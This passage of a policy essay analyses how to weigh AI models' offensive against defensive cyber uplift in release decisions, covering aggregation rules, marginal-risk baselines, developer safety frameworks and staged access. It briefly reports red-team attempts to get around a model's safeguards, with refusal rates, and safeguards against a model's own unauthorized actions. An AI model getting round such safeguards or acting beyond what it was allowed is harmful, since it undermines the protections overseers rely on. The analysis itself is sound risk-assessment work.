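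The last rule counts only protection that defenders already have. If companies with early access have installed fixes worth 0.4 points by the release date, the result is 0.4 − 1.5, or −1.1. The assessor doesn't have to rely on optimistic forecasts about patching, but still has to forecast the harm. A model that nobody has used yet would get no defensive credit, so almost any offensive uplift would block its release. The rule is more useful as a reason to give defenders early access than as a test of a new model.

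An assessor can also combine rules in sequence, first using a limit to exclude models with too high a chance of a catastrophe, then using subtraction after discounts to compare the more ordinary effects of the rest. That way, savings on software repairs don't offset the risk of a pandemic, but defensive benefits can still count in decisions about cybersecurity.

### Unequal scrutiny

The results of −8.5 and zero are for the same model. In the first calculation, the assessor asked three hard questions about defense and none about offense. Good evidence might have supported each of the three discounts, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have found no mistake.

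A developer eager to release the model could make the opposite error by discounting offense to 1.5 and leaving defense at 10, which gives +8.5. The same evidence can therefore lead to an estimate of large net harm, large net benefit or no net effect, depending on which side is examined more closely.

The weight on defense, *w*, is the share of defensive uplift that survives divided by the share of offensive uplift that survives. Here both shares are 0.15, so *w* is 1. If attackers kept 0.3 of their uplift, *w* would be 0.5. Even if defenders lose most of their uplift, an assessor cannot conclude that *w* is below 1 without knowing how much attackers lose.

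To avoid this error, the assessor can go through the same steps for both sides, from access to damage, before estimating any discount. Both sides need the same time period and standard of evidence, though the number of discounts can differ. If a plausible story is enough to discount defense, the assessor shouldn't demand published data before discounting offense.

There can be good reasons to be more cautious about offense, especially when harm is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. A safety margin like this is easier to defend if the assessor states it. Someone who disagrees can then argue about its size, which they can't do if the assessor builds in caution by not applying discounts.

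### Discounts that depend on one another

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 is correct only if 0.6 is the share of *adopters* who repair flaws in time. Using the share of all defenders instead may give a badly wrong answer. If, out of 100 defenders, 50 adopt the model and 60 repair flaws in time, the number who do both depends on how much the two groups overlap.

| Overlap between the two groups | Defenders who do both | Defensive points left after displacement |
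|---|---|---|
| Every adopter repairs in time | 50 | 2.5 |
| Adoption and repair are unrelated | 30 | 1.5 |
| As little overlap as possible | 10 | 0.5 |

The first row is probably closer to the truth than the last, because understaffed organizations tend to be slow both to adopt tools and to install patches. Multiplying the two overall shares would count that weakness twice. With offense at 1.5, correcting this error could change the net effect from zero to +1.

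Displacement also depends on adoption, since attacks can move only if some targets remain unprotected. Suppose an AI tool stops every attack on the organizations that use it, half of all organizations use it, and half of the attacks it stops move to the others. The tool then prevents a quarter of breaches (0.5 × 0.5). If a support program gets every organization to use the tool, attacks have nowhere to move and the tool prevents all breaches. An assessor who kept the displacement factor fixed at 0.5 would predict that it prevents only half, and would undervalue the program.

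An assessor can also count the same defense twice, once as a reduction in offensive uplift and once as defensive uplift. The 0.5 multiplier on the offensive score accounts for detection, but some of that detection may depend on the new model. Suppose 70% of attacks would get past existing defenses, and the new model lowers this to 50%. The assessor should multiply the offensive score by 0.7 and count the drop from 70% to 50% as defensive uplift. Multiplying by 0.5 and also crediting the detection tool would count that drop twice.

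These problems all come from scoring attack and defense separately. Estimating total harm with and without the model avoids most of them, because it counts each attack and each defense once.

### What developers and governments have written down

None of the three companies decides on release by simply subtracting one uplift from the other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to setting a fixed limit. OpenAI will not deploy a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges this from four factors, which do not include benefits to defenders: the model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already create.

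Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI worries that a model which removes bottlenecks to attacks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". When a model reaches that level, the company lists contributing to better cyberdefense among its responses, in addition to safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers, which include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much of it remains after safeguards (the residual risk) and on "the scale and probability of harm". If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI says it will add safeguards or not deploy the model.

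A limit on residual risk can permit the release of a very dangerous capability if the developer trusts its safeguards, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra was at that level. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later, after strengthening the protections against misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. It justified the release on the grounds that safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, not that defenders would gain more than attackers.

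Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives benefits a more direct role. It commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports that explain whether, and why, it believes the identified risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy doesn't specify how to weigh risks against benefits, and it doesn't single out defensive uplift. Its table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but has no threshold for cyberattacks. An assessor could use any of several aggregation rules and still meet the written requirement, as long as the report explains the judgment.

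Google comes closest to giving credit for defense specifically. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it considers defense when deciding how well to protect a model's weights from theft. It acknowledges that states might want a model that greatly helps cyberattacks, but considers stronger protection probably unwarranted because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, by contrast, it says that some defenses are difficult to build and a leak could be highly damaging.

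Google nevertheless recommends the same level of security in both cases. It doesn't recommend a higher level for weapons because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. For deployment, Google requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and its examples of what it considers don't include defensive benefits. But it may accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". So in the written rules, defense and other benefits mostly affect how closely Google guards the weights.

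The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, also uses an acceptance test. Companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and to deciding whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" before going ahead. That commitment doesn't mention benefits. Signatories also recognize that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A company relying on defensive uplift would therefore have to show how it changes the risk, rather than list it as a benefit.

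American guidance leaves more to the developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the draft's contents as voluntary best practices, so the draft does not require developers to adopt any rule for offsetting risks with benefits.

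Release decisions can account for benefits by comparing models. In its comments on the draft guidelines, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, quoted a US government report on models with downloadable weights. The report recommended against restricting them more strictly than alternatives with "a similar balance of benefits and risks". Following this recommendation would treat comparable models equally, but it wouldn't establish whether that balance is acceptable.

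### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

That report's comparison concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Low marginal risk is different from an offsetting benefit, because if attackers already have a similar model, withholding the new one prevents less harm whether or not the new model helps defenders.

The result of combining offensive and defensive uplift depends on the baseline used to measure them. Guo and colleagues count threats that AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. For its threshold on helping novices with biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with tools available in 2021, while Google's baseline for its misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI. When deciding on safeguards, both companies can also consider other developers' current models.

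Suppose attacks would cause $100 million of damage a year without AI, $160 million with existing models, and $165 million once a new model comes out. The marginal risk is $65 million compared with no AI and $5 million compared with existing models. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the $5 million figure, because that is the damage it could prevent by holding back. A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry needs the $65 million figure, which is the damage added by AI as a whole.

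A limit on the damage each release adds can still allow a large total increase. If ten models in a row each raise expected damage by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though each release would pass a marginal limit of 10% and each developer can correctly claim to have made little difference.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm this rigorously. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest, but if several developers followed the same rule, their safeguards could still weaken toward the level of the least careful developer's.

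Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If that argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic relies on the argument and the industry's overall risk is high, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to promote regulation.

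An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could determine how fast AI advances. However, the new policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which makes it harder to present a small addition to a dangerous situation as safe. Anthropic also commits that, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

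Google treats other models as one factor among several. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, it considers its own release unlikely to add much risk.

Assessors should measure defensive and offensive uplift against the same baseline. Suppose a new model adds 10 points to each side compared with having no AI, but only 2 points compared with existing models. An assessor who used the first baseline for defense and the second for offense would report a net defensive gain of 8 points, even though the model helps both sides equally on either baseline. If defenders could already have found a flaw with an older model, assessors should credit the new one only with finding it sooner or at lower cost.

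### Defense in a quantitative risk model

A developer that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has to decide how much is sufficient. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticizes the usual practice of testing for a dangerous capability and then adding safeguards, because nobody measures the risk itself or how far the safeguards reduce it. Its models estimate risk as the product of four factors:

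expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The paper uses these factors to estimate offensive uplift, but an assessor could also use them to estimate defensive uplift. More arrests would reduce the number of attackers, faster patching would lower their chance of success, and better backups would reduce the damage.

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage |
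|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 | 10 | 5% | $1 million | $50 million |
| Only attackers use it | 130 | 12 | 6% | $1 million | $93.6 million |
| Both sides use it | 130 | 12 | 4% | $0.8 million | $49.9 million |

Attackers' use of the model raises damage by 87%, and defenders' use then lowers it by 47%. Damage ends up almost unchanged, because the 47% applies to the higher total. When the factors multiply in this way, an assessor has to compare total harm with and without the model, because subtracting one percentage from the other would wrongly give a 40% rise.

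The paper also breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, so a defensive tool can be modeled at the step it affects. A better email filter, for instance, would lower the chance of getting in but not the chance of stealing files afterward. The models link the factors in a Bayesian network, where the probability of one factor can depend on another. If understaffing makes an organization slow both to adopt tools and to repair flaws, the network can represent that shared cause instead of applying a separate discount for each delay.

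To handle uncertainty, the paper uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that experts consider plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. An assessor could apply several of the aggregation rules to the resulting distribution of outcomes, by comparing average harm, examining bad cases, or estimating the chance that harm exceeds a fixed limit.

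Adding defense would take considerable work. The paper estimates attackers' gains from scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. An assessor would need a similar way to estimate actual patching, detection and recovery from tests of defensive skill. The nine models also cover different kinds of attack separately, so the assessor would have to connect them to represent criminals who switch from ransomware to data theft. The models measure harm in dollars, so the assessor would also have to account separately for deaths and for how losses are distributed between groups.

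The most important inputs are also the least reliable. The nine experts in the study behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they cause, than about the chance of success. Their disagreement grew as the AI tasks became harder. Quantities also account for most of the gap between the humans' estimates and those of language models. The paper therefore recommends against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now. The model's structure is still useful because two assessors who disagree about a release can use it to identify the factor they disagree about.

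### Changing who gets access

A developer can also change the combined effect of offensive and defensive uplift by choosing who gets the model. OpenAI's framework includes trust-based access as a possible safeguard, on the grounds that approved users will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its automatic filters on biological and chemical topics. Google considers the scale of a deployment, since a small private one may be much less risky than a public one.

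In the invented case, suppose the developer first gives the model only to vetted defenders. The factor for attackers' access and use falls from 0.3 to 0.05 rather than to zero, because some attackers may still steal an account or get approved under a false identity. Adoption by defenders falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Offense is then worth 0.25 points and defense 0.6, for a net gain of 0.35. Suppose also that this head start raises the share of timely repairs from 0.6 to 0.8 once everyone gets the model. Defense is then worth 2 points, while offense stays at 1.5.

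| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted defenders only | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.70 |
| Vetted defenders, then everyone | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |

The staged release does best here, even though the full release had no net benefit. These figures keep the displacement factor at 0.5, but more attacks might move elsewhere when fewer defenders are protected. If the factor fell to 0.3 in the first period, that period's gain would shrink to 0.11 but stay positive.

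Restricting access can also bring a model's risk under a fixed limit. If the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to attackers' access, cutting their access to a sixth reduces the high estimate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 30,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Restricting access works less well if a single user could cause the catastrophe, because the attackers who still get access may be the most determined.

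When the two effects start out equal, safeguards within a public model can achieve something similar, but only if they block a larger share of offensive use than of defensive use. If each side gains 1.5 points, a filter that stops 90% of offensive use and 20% of defensive use leaves attackers with 0.15 points and defenders with 1.2, a net defensive gain of 1.05. A filter that stopped 50% of both would leave the net effect at zero.

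OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of these measures. The company planned a broad release, but offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in a series of ten would still succeed about 59% of the time, though OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

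The restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that checks could slow or stop legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the checks could also affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if software connects directly to the model, the task stops. An assessor estimating defensive uplift should therefore test the version that defenders will get. For offensive uplift, scores from a test with the safeguards switched off should not be used to estimate what attackers can do with the public version, unless attackers can remove the safeguards or steal the weights.

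A staged release also lets the developer replace forecasts with measurements. The developer could widen access once most affected systems have the fixes, and delay if detected misuse rises or vetted accounts prove easy to steal. These measurements are useful only while the developer can still act on them, so it should set these conditions in advance and gather the evidence before attackers are likely to get a comparable model elsewhere.
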